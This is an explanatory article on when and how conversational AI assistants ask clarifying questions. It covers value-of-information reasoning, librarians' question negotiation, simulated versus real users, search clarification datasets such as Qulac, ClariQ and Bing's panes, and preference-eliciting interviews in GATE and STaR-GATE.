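# Clarifying and counter-questions in conversational AI

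## What an assistant's questions are for, and what they cost

Conversational assistants are programs that take requests and reply in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text how to continue a document or dialogue. An assistant can answer a request immediately or ask a question first. A good question can prevent an answer that misses what the user wanted, but every question makes the user wait, read and type.

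If a user types only "recommend a laptop", the assistant might guess what the user wants and name a popular mid-priced model. It might name the same model but begin with "Assuming you want something for office work at around $900". This is a *stated assumption*, which tells the user how the assistant interpreted the request so that the user can correct it. The assistant might instead ask, "What will you mostly use it for?" before recommending anything. This is a *clarifying question*, asked to find out which of several things the user means or to get a detail needed for the answer. Or the assistant might ask, "What does your present laptop stop you from doing?" This is a *counter-question*, asked in place of an answer to make the user say or think more. The user may then conclude that the old laptop only needs more memory.

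*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies agents that research a topic and write a long answer. It sorts their replies to incomplete queries into clarifying questions, stated assumptions, and answers that give no sign the agent noticed a gap. It has no category for counter-questions, which are more typical of teaching and therapy than of search.

*Socratic questioning* is a series of questions meant to lead a person to an answer that the questioner withholds. *Socratic prompting* means instructing a model to work by asking questions, either of the user or of itself. *Intent elicitation* means drawing out goals, preferences or constraints that the user has not stated. An assistant that asks a clarifying question lacks something the user can supply, whereas a Socratic tutor already has the answer and wants the student to find it. The natural way to evaluate a clarifying question is therefore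 to check whether it improves the assistant's answer, but this is a poor test of a tutor's question.

### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An *ambiguous request* can be read in two or more ways. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gives the example of someone who enters a room full of jackets and asks, "What size is that jacket?" *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses a database query for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, which may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers.

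An *underspecified request* may have a clear aim but lacks details needed to meet it well. For example, "Recommend a laptop" leaves out the budget and the intended use. *LHAW* (2026), a work on long tasks for AI agents, uses the term more strictly, only for requests that an agent cannot complete without the missing information. The laptop request would not count as underspecified under that definition, because an assistant could complete it by recommending any laptop.

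The distinction matters because ambiguous requests tend to have few readings, while each missing detail multiplies the number of things the user might want. In the two datasets that Saparina and Lapata used for training, an ambiguous question had a little over two valid answers on average. If a laptop buyer leaves out three details, each with three plausible values, there are 27 possible combinations.

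*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures underspecification by the number of missing facts an assistant needs to be sure of the answer. In its example of a guessing game, a player who knows only that an animal can swim must decide whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. A question about gills is enough if the animal is a shark, but to identify a penguin the player must also ask about eggs and feathers. So even a perfect questioner cannot always know in advance how many questions a request will take. On logic problems with two missing facts, the models tested underestimated how many facts were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

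### When a question pays

The basic rule is to ask a question when the expected improvement in the assistant's reply exceeds the question's cost. The rule comes from decision theory, where Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard worked out the value of information in the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to assistants built on language models. Let V be the expected value of the best reply the assistant can give, given its current beliefs about the user. Each possible answer to a question would change those beliefs, and therefore the best reply and its value. The value of the question is the average of these new values, weighted by the probability of each answer, minus V. The assistant should ask only if the question's value is greater than c, its cost to the user.

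Suppose the laptop buyer wants a machine for office work with probability 0.7 and for video editing with probability 0.3. The right recommendation is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing office work has an expected value of 0.7. An assistant that asks will get the recommendation right, for a value of 1 − c, so asking is better when c is below 0.3. If the assistant were 95% sure of office work, asking would be better only when c was below 0.05.

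Whether to ask depends on the harm a wrong reply would do as well as on the assistant's doubt. If a wrong reply is worth −1, as a non-refundable purchase might be, a guess with a 70% chance of being right is worth only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a question that would settle the matter is worth asking if its penalty is below 0.6. Khebour and Krishnaswamy score their test this way, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a penalty of 0.1 per question. Under this scoring, such a question is worth asking unless the assistant is already 95% sure. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), call for a similar comparison, expressed in words rather than numbers.

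A question is worthless if no answer to it would change the reply, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this objection to methods that pick the question that most reduces uncertainty.

Besides guessing or asking, the assistant could answer both readings in one reply, recommending one laptop for the office and another for video. The user then gets the right recommendation but has to read past the wrong one. If the extra length lowers the reply's value by d, the reply is worth 1 − d. It beats the guess when d is below 0.3 and beats the question when d is below c. With c at 0.2 and d at 0.1, the guess is worth 0.7, the question 0.8 and the double answer 0.9, so asking is better than guessing, but answering both readings is best.

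Answering every reading has less of an advantage over asking a question as the number of readings grows. If each further reading adds another 0.1 of length while one question at 0.2 still settles which reading the user meant, the two replies tie at three readings and the question is better at four. Saparina and Lapata, who trained a model to list each reading with its own answer, allow at most five readings and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more. Covering every reading is not an option for many actions, since an assistant can describe two flights but should not book both.

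A stated assumption relies on the user to object if it is wrong. If users always notice and correct a wrong assumption, and having to correct it reduces the reply's value by k, the reply is worth 1 − 0.3k on average, because three users in ten have something to correct.

| Reply to the laptop request | Expected value | Better than a question when |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.7 | c is above 0.3 |
| Clarifying question | 1 − c | |
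| Both readings answered | 1 − d | d is below c |
| Stated assumption, always corrected if wrong | 1 − 0.3k | 0.3k is below c |

If correcting an assumption takes about as much effort as answering a question, stating the assumption is clearly better than asking. It is less attractive when users overlook the mistake or when the action is hard to undo. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method estimates the value of asking and of acting before each turn, taking into account that users may correct a mistake. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the method asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall, while the other methods asked more. In a separate test on household tasks, without corrections, it satisfied 56 to 59% of a user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, which used about five times as many questions.

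Dong and colleagues report similar success with a method that matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. But both methods rely on a language model to estimate their probabilities. If the model's estimate leaves out the possibility that the buyer might edit video, all the probability goes to office work, and the method computes that a question has no value. The calculation is therefore better at preventing *over-asking*, which is asking when the request was already complete, than *under-asking*, which is guessing when a question was needed. Studies often report an *ask rate*, the share of requests to which a model replies with a question before answering. This rate doesn't distinguish between the two errors, since an assistant may ask questions on roughly half of all requests and choose the wrong half.

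### Librarians, speakers and the shared initiative

Librarians faced this problem long before programmers did. Robert Taylor's 1968 paper *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* uses taped interviews with librarians and information specialists to describe how a need becomes a question. The need starts as a vague dissatisfaction that the person cannot put into words (the "visceral" need), then becomes a rambling description in the mind (the "conscious" need) and then a clear statement (the "formalized" need). By the time the person speaks to the librarian, they have usually recast the question to fit what the library seems able to deliver (the "compromised" need). A skilled librarian works back from that question to the need behind it.

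Taylor's examples show how far a request can be from the underlying need. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into work on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. Another person wanted to verify that a certain place existed, but needed information on rat repellents. Librarians tried to establish the subject, the inquirer's purpose and background, how the request fitted the library's files, and what sort of answer the inquirer would accept. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most critical of these, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they want it. So "What do you need it for?" may be a better question for the laptop buyer than "How much memory?"

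Taylor had no measurements, and he chose librarians whose clients were highly motivated, so his account records what skilled practitioners believed. *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* (Goldin, 2026) describes "neutral questioning", a method Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney published in 1986. The librarian asks about the person's situation and intended use instead of guessing at the topic. Dewdney's field research found that users got more helpful answers from librarians trained in this method.

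*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a man who asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", and answers no only after he says "yeah". Her question is part of what Clark and Brennan call grounding, the process by which speakers come to believe that they have understood one another well enough "for current purposes". The precision they need depends on the purpose. Gossip requires little, but people will repeat a telephone number digit by digit.

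Clark and Brennan argue that speakers try to keep their joint effort low. Saying something imperfect and letting the listener help repair it can take less work overall than composing a perfect utterance, so a vague request is a sensible way to begin. But the effort of repair depends on the medium. Typing takes more effort than speaking, and changing speakers is harder at a keyboard than face to face, so people who type try to do more in each turn. For a chat assistant, this favours a longer answer over an extra exchange.

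Davies (2006) tested the theory on coded dialogues and found stronger support for the principle that speakers save their own effort rather than the pair's. If that holds for users of assistants, a short request may be an attempt to leave the work to the assistant, and a question returns that work to the user.

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* lists twelve principles for systems in which either the program or the user can take the initiative. One recommends using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while considering that a question may bother the user needlessly. His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment.

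LookOut offered help that nobody had requested, so it needed one threshold for asking and another for acting. Suppose, again with invented values, that drafting an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not. Asking first is worth 0.8 if the user wants the appointment and 0.6 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 1. The program should stay silent when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. A user busy with other work would find an unwanted appointment more annoying, which raises the threshold for acting. Horvitz also preferred doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week. A laptop assistant could similarly recommend a price range and screen size before recommending a specific model.

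According to Khebour and Krishnaswamy, Tim Paek and Horvitz combined these two lines of work in 2000, when they treated building shared understanding as a choice between acting and asking, based on expected utility.

### Simulated users and real people

Testing whether an assistant asks good questions requires someone to answer them. Many recent tests use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user and has information the assistant must ask for. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which introduces a test called VagueBench, gives its simulated user a set of hidden aims and details. If the assistant asks which area the user would like to dine in, the simulated user names only the area. The instructions in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also cover lazy questions. If the assistant asks only for "more details", the simulated user must ask it to be specific.

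This arrangement lets researchers test many models on the same hidden facts, repeat the conversation thousands of times, and record which question brought out which fact. They need that record because a correct final answer is weak evidence that a model asked good questions. Huang and colleagues note that on MediQ, a medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60 to 70% of cases right from the incomplete first description alone. In their own problems in mathematics, logic and gene regulation, an algorithm returns the value of whatever the model asks for, and they check whether the facts gathered are enough to determine the answer.

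Simulated users don't imitate people very convincingly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, who played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. These simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give a name, an email address and an order number all at once, whereas a person might only mention a return "under Sarah".

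A simulated user can bias a test of an assistant's questions in either direction. If it volunteers everything, the assistant has little to ask about and questions look useless. Under a strict rule against volunteering, it withholds things a person would have mentioned anyway, which makes questions look more valuable than they are. Developers also train assistants with simulated users, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes, so the bias can affect the assistants themselves.

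The burden a question puts on the user is even harder to simulate, because a simulated user answers patiently and never leaves. Khebour and Krishnaswamy set a penalty of 0.1 for a question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages that exceed a word budget. In both cases the researchers choose c, and their results show the effects of that choice. Only tests with real people can show how soon a user loses patience, or whether the user knew the answer at all.

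Studies with people also have limits. In Zhou and colleagues' study, crowd workers acted out a customer's goals from written instructions, so they weren't making purchases of their own, and each task had only three conversations. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

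## Web search: one clarifying question before the results

Search is convenient for testing clarifying questions because researchers already have collections of queries for which human judges have marked the relevant pages. If the right page moves up the list after a user answers a question, how far it moves measures how useful the question was. Before search researchers adopted this measure, Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, tried to predict how useful a question would be from its likely answers.

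### Ranking questions by their likely answers

Rao and Daumé used StackExchange, a network of websites where people post problems and others help solve them. Readers often ask for a missing detail in a comment, and the author then edits the post or replies. Rao and Daumé extracted 77,097 of these exchanges from three of the network's computing sites. Each consists of a post, the first question a reader asked about it, and the author's answer.

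In their main example, someone wants help configuring environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. A reader could sensibly ask which version of Ubuntu the author has. The make of the author's wifi card is unlikely to matter. Asking whether the author runs one exact build of the system is too narrow, since "no" or "I don't know" would help very little. So a good question needs a likely answer that is also useful, and the formula multiplies the two:

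value of question q for post p = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a), summed over the possible answers a

P is the probability of getting answer a, and U is how complete the post would be with that answer added. The formula is close to the value of information, but it leaves out the burden of asking and the value of the post as it stands. Neither omission affects the ranking of questions that are equally burdensome to ask, but without those terms the method can't be used to decide whether to ask at all.

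The ranking has four steps:

1. A search program finds the ten posts most similar to the new one. The questions readers asked about those posts become the candidate questions, and the authors' answers become the possible answers.
2. A neural network reads the post and a candidate question and predicts roughly what the answer will be. A possible answer gets a higher P if it is close to this prediction and if its original question resembles the candidate.
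3. A second network estimates U for the post with each possible answer added.
4. The program multiplies P by U for each answer, adds up the results, and sorts the questions by their totals.

U is the weak point. The data don't record whether an answer helped anyone solve the problem, so Rao and Daumé trained the network to output 1 for the answer the post's author gave and 0 for answers from similar posts. U is therefore closer to measuring whether an answer gives the kind of detail people supply for such a post than whether it is useful.

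Ten experts in Unix administration judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, two experts per post. They rarely agreed on the single best question (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other. The method's top choice was a favourite of at least one expert for 27.7% of posts, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network with the same information and 17.5% for a random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the question a reader had actually asked from the candidates, the differences between the neural methods were no longer statistically significant. The results support learning from people's past questions more than they support the formula itself.

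*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) estimates how useful a clarifying question is without any human data. Several language models answer the same query, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If the answers vary widely, the query is probably vague. A simulated user then answers each candidate question, the models try the query again, and the program keeps the question that reduced the variation most. A question that leaves the models' answers unchanged gets no credit, which partly addresses Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' objection to choosing questions by uncertainty alone. But the method tries only one simulated answer per question instead of averaging over several, and the models can agree on the same wrong guess.

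### Qulac, ClariQ and the best question in hindsight

*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani, Crestani and Croft, 2019) presents Qulac, a dataset based on 198 queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Each query has several "facets", or needs that a person might have had when typing it, and the dataset has 762 facets in all.

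Crowd workers acting as an assistant looked through three pages of search results to see what a query might mean, then wrote six questions about it. Two experts removed bad and duplicate questions and wrote new ones for facets that no question covered. The final set had 2,639 questions. Other workers were given a query, one facet and one question, and answered as if the facet described what they were looking for.

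To score a question, the search program ranks pages using the query alone, then ranks them again with the question and answer added. The simplest measure is P@1, the share of cases in which the first result is relevant to the user's facet. Aliannejadi and Crestani say in their abstract that one good question improves P@1 by over 170%, but their detailed results show an improvement of 158%, from 19.3% to 49.9%, and 173% for a related measure.

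No real system could achieve this, because the researchers chose the "good question" in hindsight. For each facet, they tried the candidate questions with their recorded answers and kept the one that ranked a relevant page highest. If two people type "dinosaur" and only one wants a book, this method can save the question about books for that person. A real system has no information about either person, so it must ask both the same first question.

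Choosing the best question in hindsight also counts lucky successes as gains. Suppose a query has ten candidate questions, and each has a 10% chance of bringing a relevant page to the top because of a stray word. If the chances are independent, at least one of the ten will succeed 65% of the time, although any question chosen in advance will succeed only 10% of the time. The hindsight figure is the average of each user's largest gain, so it can never be lower than the average gain from the best single question and is usually well above it.

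A trained selector, which had to choose before seeing the answer, did much worse. The Qulac column below comes from the main comparison, which also includes conversations with earlier questions. The other column is for ClariQ, Qulac's successor.

| Share of cases with a relevant first result | Qulac | ClariQ, test queries |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| Best automatic selector | 26.6% | 24.5% |
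| Best question in hindsight | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| Worst question in hindsight | 14.5% | 0.0% |

In Qulac, the selector's questions improved the ranking for 45% of facets and made it worse for 19%. Some of the questions that made it worse were good ones. When a user typed "sit and reach test", the system asked whether they wanted to know how to perform the test. They answered "Yes, I do", but the relevant page then fell sharply in the ranking, probably because the exchange shared no words with it. For "euclid", the question "Do you want a biography?" and the answer "Yes" improved the ranking a lot, perhaps because relevant pages contain the word "biography".

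A poor question can also score well if the user gives a helpful answer. One worker who was asked about recent news from the *Rocky Mountain News* replied that they only wanted a list of its sports reporters, and the ranking improved. Retrieval gain therefore depends on the question, the search program and what the user volunteers. Aliannejadi and Crestani didn't test whether inviting the user to say more would have worked equally well.

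*ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) introduced ClariQ as a public competition. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes the full dataset, which has 298 topics. Of these, 48 have only one meaning, so the dataset can also test whether a system can identify when to ask. Annotators scored each request from 1 (no need for a question) to 4 (highly ambiguous). "What is average charitable donation?" scored 1, and a request for information on "worm" scored 4. The best program for predicting these scores reached an F1 of 0.61 out of 1 on the test requests.

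Choosing the question was harder. On the queries set aside for development, the strongest selector raised P@1 from 20.6% to 30.0%. On the test queries, three of the six selectors did worse than asking nothing. All six also scored slightly lower than asking nothing on mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first relevant page is nearer the top. So the collection contained helpful questions, but the selectors seldom found them for new topics.

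The competition's organizers knew that a question could improve retrieval and still be strange to ask. In their example, a system asks someone interested in the Zurich zoo about its opening hours, then asks whether they want to know how many elephants it has, which happens to be what they want. The organizers therefore planned to have people rate questions for naturalness as well as relevance.

### What Bing's users clicked

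Microsoft's search engine Bing shows a "clarification pane" between the search bar and the results, with a question and up to five clickable answers. Users can ignore the question, whereas the crowd workers had to answer.

In *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval* (2020), Zamani, Dumais and colleagues developed ways to write these questions from Bing's logs. If people often search for a topic and then add a word to their query, the added word shows what the original query left out. A program combines these additions with the type of thing the user is searching for and fills in a template such as "What would you like to know about ___?" The researchers then trained a neural network on the program's questions and refined it by rewarding questions estimated to be more useful. Annotators rated 38% of the final network's questions good, 60.4% fair and 1.5% bad. According to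 *MIMICS* (2020), a public dataset of Bing's panes, Bing also uses page content and a classification of things and their relations.

In a week-long experiment, 2.5 million users saw panes with a question, and another 2.5 million saw the same kind of answers under the fixed title "select one to refine your search". The panes with questions got 48.57% more clicks. This is good evidence that a question attracts more attention than a list of suggestions, but a click doesn't show that the user found what they wanted.

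Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied 74.6 million appearances of a pane. The most common question, "What would you like to know about ___?", got relatively few clicks. More specific questions, such as "Who are you shopping for?", got many more, and "What are you trying to do?" got several times as many clicks as "Which ___ do you mean?" That fits Robert Taylor's view that librarians learn most by asking about a person's purpose. The click rates are relative to the average pane, so they don't show how many people ignored the panes.

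Which queries seem to need a clarifying question most depends on whether the measure is Qulac's retrieval scores or users' clicks. In Qulac, the best question, chosen in hindsight, improved retrieval more for ambiguous queries than for queries with several aspects of one topic, and more for short queries than for long ones. In Bing, clarification panes for queries with several aspects got about twice as many clicks as panes for ambiguous queries, and clicks rose with the length of the query. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning of an ambiguous query often dominates and that the top results already cover it. Qulac counts each facet as a separate case, however few people have that need, so it can overstate the value of asking about rare meanings.

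A poor question seems to do little harm in this setting. Zamani, Dumais and colleagues gave five people four search tasks and asked what they thought of irrelevant panes. The participants didn't think these had made the search worse, and one compared them to eBay suggesting hair curlers to someone looking at iPhones. In a second study, 24 people used the search engine for their own searches for two weeks and rated the pane 9.14 out of 10. Both groups were small, and participants could skip a bad question because the results were always visible below the pane, whereas an assistant that asks before answering makes people wait. *User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search* (2021) warns that questions in search carry a higher risk of dissatisfaction, and presents a model that uses the query, results and pane to predict how much people will engage with the pane.

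### Questions written by language models

In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use language models to write clarifying questions, answer them and judge them. In one method, a model lists facets of a query and then writes a question for each. In another, GPT-4 writes questions from the same prompt at several settings of "temperature", which controls how varied its output is. A model scores the questions on relevance and how well they would clarify the query, and the ten best are kept. GPT-3.5 then answers as a simulated user, with random settings for how much it writes and how likely it is to reveal what the user wants.

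In the evaluation stage, three copies of GPT-4o acted as a strict, a typical and a lenient judge and scored each question on seven qualities. They gave the questions from the temperature method 8.4 out of 10 for usefulness, and those from ClariQ's crowd workers 4.2. The crowd workers' questions averaged under 10 words, and 81% asked for a yes or no. Those from the temperature method averaged almost 16 words, and 73% offered a choice. Offering a choice is usually more helpful to the user than asking for a yes or no, but not always. For "Tell me about defender", GPT-4 asked whether the user meant a legal, sports or cybersecurity defender, and a crowd worker asked about a television series, but the user wanted the Land Rover.

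Questions from the temperature method scored higher than human-written ones on nDCG@10, which rewards placing relevant pages high among the first ten. This held for all four ranking programs when GPT-3.5 answered both sets of questions. The scores were 0.298 against 0.280 with a word-matching program, and 0.704 against 0.622 with one based on Llama, Meta's language model. Results on other measures were less consistent. Questions that GPT-4 wrote from a plain prompt scored lower than the human-written ones on mean reciprocal rank with three of the four programs.

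Mean reciprocal rank is lower than P@1 in every reported result for machine-written questions. That can't happen on the same cases, because a relevant first result counts as 1 in both. The two measures must come from different cases or calculations, or one of them is wrong, so I would be cautious about the size of the gains. The comparison also has no condition without a question, so it can't show how much asking helped. The human questions were fairly easy to beat, since ClariQ's workers had to cover many facets of a query and weren't trying to find the one best question.

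The simulated judges agreed closely with one another, but they were copies of one model, so their agreement shows consistency more than accuracy. Thirty crowd workers ranked questions from five sources and, like the judges, put the temperature method first and the human-written questions last. This makes it unlikely that the judges simply favoured text from a related model. For the simulated answers, the judges matched human raters 75% of the time on overall quality but only 53% on naturalness.

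Human raters and simulated judges both slightly preferred GPT-3.5's answers to human ones overall, but searches using human answers to the same questions generally returned better pages. In the "defender" example, the human answer named the Land Rover. GPT-3.5 wrote only that it was interested in "a specific vehicle model", which sounds natural enough but leaves out the words the search program needed.

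Siro and colleagues also tried the method on ShARC, a dataset of questions about official rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. In ShARC, 99% of the human-written questions were yes-or-no questions, usually to check one condition of a rule. The judges again preferred the temperature method's broader questions, but the test didn't measure whether the answers would have led to a correct decision.

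## GATE: a model that interviews users about their preferences

A search engine's question usually concerns a single query, but an assistant that picks someone's news every morning has to know much more about them, including things they have never put into words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed getting this information through an interview. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model questions a person for a few minutes, then predicts that person's judgments on new cases.

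In the final version of the paper, which has the same title, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea with an imaginary reader. Asked to describe their tastes in writing, the reader mentions liking science, especially AI and outer space, and disliking finance. In the interview, the model asks about hobbies and whether the reader enjoys articles about them. The reader plays tennis and reads a lot about it, but can't think of any other sport they like. They already knew they liked tennis, but mentioned it only when asked about hobbies. A program with these answers can recommend an article on Serena Williams's serve and skip one on basketball.

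### Examples, yes-or-no questions and open questions

At each turn, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, receives a description of the task and the conversation so far. Its instructions are to write the most informative next question, cover something new, avoid jargon and not ask for too much at once. Li and colleagues tested three forms of interview:

- The model invents examples for the person to label, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine".
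- The model asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness.
- The model asks open questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why.

An example is concrete and may be a case the person had never considered, but someone who rejects the cookery article might dislike cooking in general or only that article. A yes-or-no question can cover a whole topic and is easy to answer. An open question can bring out interests the model would not have guessed, but it takes more thought to answer. In early trials, Li and colleagues also let the model converse freely, but it repeated itself or lost track of the task.

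They describe the aim as minimizing a weighted sum:

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is what the person has told the model, and C(s) is the effort it took. A measures how far the model's predictions, f̂(s), are from the person's own judgments, f. The weights α and β set how much effort and error matter, much as the penalty c did for a single question. The experiments gave everyone five minutes, so they compare what each form of interview achieves in that time and don't test when the model should stop asking.

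### The test with 388 people

Each participant did one of three tasks, using one method for up to five minutes and then judging the test cases. Depending on the task, they judged whether they would like to read each of 16 articles, whether stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 strings looked like a well-formed email address. Most participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and some in the email task were computer science students.

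For comparison, some people wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, which GPT-4 used in place of an interview. In the article task, two more groups labelled real news articles, chosen either at random or to cover a range of topics.

One of the real interviews used yes-or-no questions about when it is ethical to steal bread. The model first asked about stealing a loaf to feed a starving child, and the participant said yes, because it would help a child in need. It then asked about someone who could afford the bread but found the store closed, and the participant said no, because the thief would damage the store. Someone asked to write down when stealing bread is acceptable would probably think of hunger and poverty. The question about the closed store brought out a concern about damage, which could matter in other cases.

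The score is based on the probability GPT-4 assigns to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 puts the chance of "yes" at 0.8, that probability is 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no. Li and colleagues calculated how much this figure had improved after each minute of the interview, then took the area under the resulting curve, which favors methods that improve predictions sooner. For example, if two methods both end a five-minute interview with an improvement of 0.2, but one gets there after one minute and the other rises from zero only between minutes three and four, their areas are 0.9 and 0.3.

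Li and colleagues chart the gains for each form instead of listing them, but they state which were statistically significant.

| Method | People (articles, bread, email) | Compared with no information from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Generated examples | 30, 30, 20 | Significantly better in all three tasks |
| Yes-or-no questions | 31, 30, 19 | Significantly better for articles and bread |
| Open questions | 31, 31, 19 | Significantly better for articles and bread |
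| Written descriptions | 30, 30, 26 | Slightly worse for email |

Yes-or-no questions scored higher than written descriptions in all three tasks, though not significantly for bread. Open questions did significantly better than written descriptions for articles and email, and about as well for bread. Open questions also beat both kinds of article labelling. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that GATE outscored written descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons, although three forms of GATE and three tasks would give nine comparisons.

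The email result is less impressive than it sounds, because the written descriptions there were less useful than no description at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Open questions beat these descriptions, but only generated examples did significantly better than no interview, perhaps because people can recognize a valid address more easily than they can state the rules for one. But with about 20 people per form, the email task is too small to show which form is best.

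When Li and colleagues looked only at predictions after the full five minutes, GATE's advantage was generally less significant. The interviews mainly gathered useful information sooner, and later questions may have added little. When the newer GPT-4o made predictions from the same transcripts, open questions still significantly beat written descriptions and both kinds of labelling for articles, but lagged behind for email. GPT-4o relied too much on careless answers, such as one from a participant who said an address didn't need a period after the @ sign.

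Participants also rated the mental effort from 1 to 7. They generally found interviews less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes-or-no questions. People who wrote descriptions tended to overestimate how well they had covered their preferences. After they saw the test cases, their average rating of this coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread.

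A model can also spoil an interview by pursuing one topic too long. When Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an openly available model, its overall results for articles were similar to GPT-4's. But after one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, the model kept asking about emergency shelters and disaster planning. The participant eventually asked to talk about running instead, but Mixtral then asked about running as preparation for emergencies.

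Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, a follow-up by a group that includes all four of GATE's authors, tested whether a calculation could choose better questions. GPT-4 first lists ten features of articles, such as whether they discuss science. The program then assumes that people choose between articles a and b as follows:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(θ · φ(a) − θ · φ(b))

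φ records which features an article has, θ records how much the person likes each feature, and σ turns the difference into a probability. If a scores 1 point more than b, the person chooses it about 73% of the time. The program keeps many possible versions of θ, picks the comparison expected to reduce its uncertainty about them most, and updates them after the answer. GPT-4 puts the comparison into ordinary language.

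About 40 people used each version for five minutes, then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. The calculated comparisons led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 chose. From the same answers, the calculation also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions far outperformed both kinds of comparison. But Handa and colleagues report that their full method, which uses the calculation both to choose questions and to predict choices, did better than existing methods that rely on a language model alone. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and Gray, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to several types of question. It improved early investment recommendations compared with methods that used only a language model, but all the investors were simulated.

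The best way to ask may also depend on the person. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of a system called Ditto, reactions to being questioned seemed to vary more by user than by task. Participants also began to develop preferences about how the system questioned them.

### Do the questions create the preferences?

An interview may change the preferences it is meant to discover. The participant may have had no view on damage to shops until the model asked about the closed store. If they then apply that view to the test cases, the model gets credit for predicting a judgment it helped to produce. This worry is more plausible because participants rated the interviews about bread and email as raising more issues they hadn't previously considered than the interviews about articles did.

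Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing interviewed participants with those who had written descriptions. For each test case, they plotted the share of each group that answered yes. The shares were generally close, so they concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences.

The check could detect a large shift in one direction, but it compares different people and looks only at group averages. The model asks each person different questions, so it might make one person stricter about theft and another more lenient, leaving the average unchanged. The groups were also small. In the bread task, 91 people were interviewed and 30 wrote a description, so on a case that divides people evenly, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about ten percentage points. Writing a description may also have shaped the comparison group's preferences.

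Participants could also look back at their interviews while judging the test cases. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with an earlier answer, but couldn't check whether they did. Anyone who tried to stay consistent with the interview would have made the model look more accurate. A stronger test would have each person judge the same cases before and after an interview, and a control group judge them twice without an interview.

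### STaR-GATE: training on the best questions

GATE relies on a model's existing ability to ask questions. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to do it better. They combined 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with 110 invented people to make 25,500 pairs, of which they kept 500 for testing. For each pair, GPT-4 read the person's full description and wrote a personalized "gold" answer. Training then went through these steps:

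1. The small model talks to a simulated user ten times about the same request, asking up to three questions each time. It can't see the person's description.
2. For each conversation, the original model calculates how probable the gold answer is, given the request and the conversation. The program keeps the conversation that makes it most probable.
3. The current model writes its own answer based on that conversation.
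4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the chosen questions and the answer, then repeat the process with the new model.

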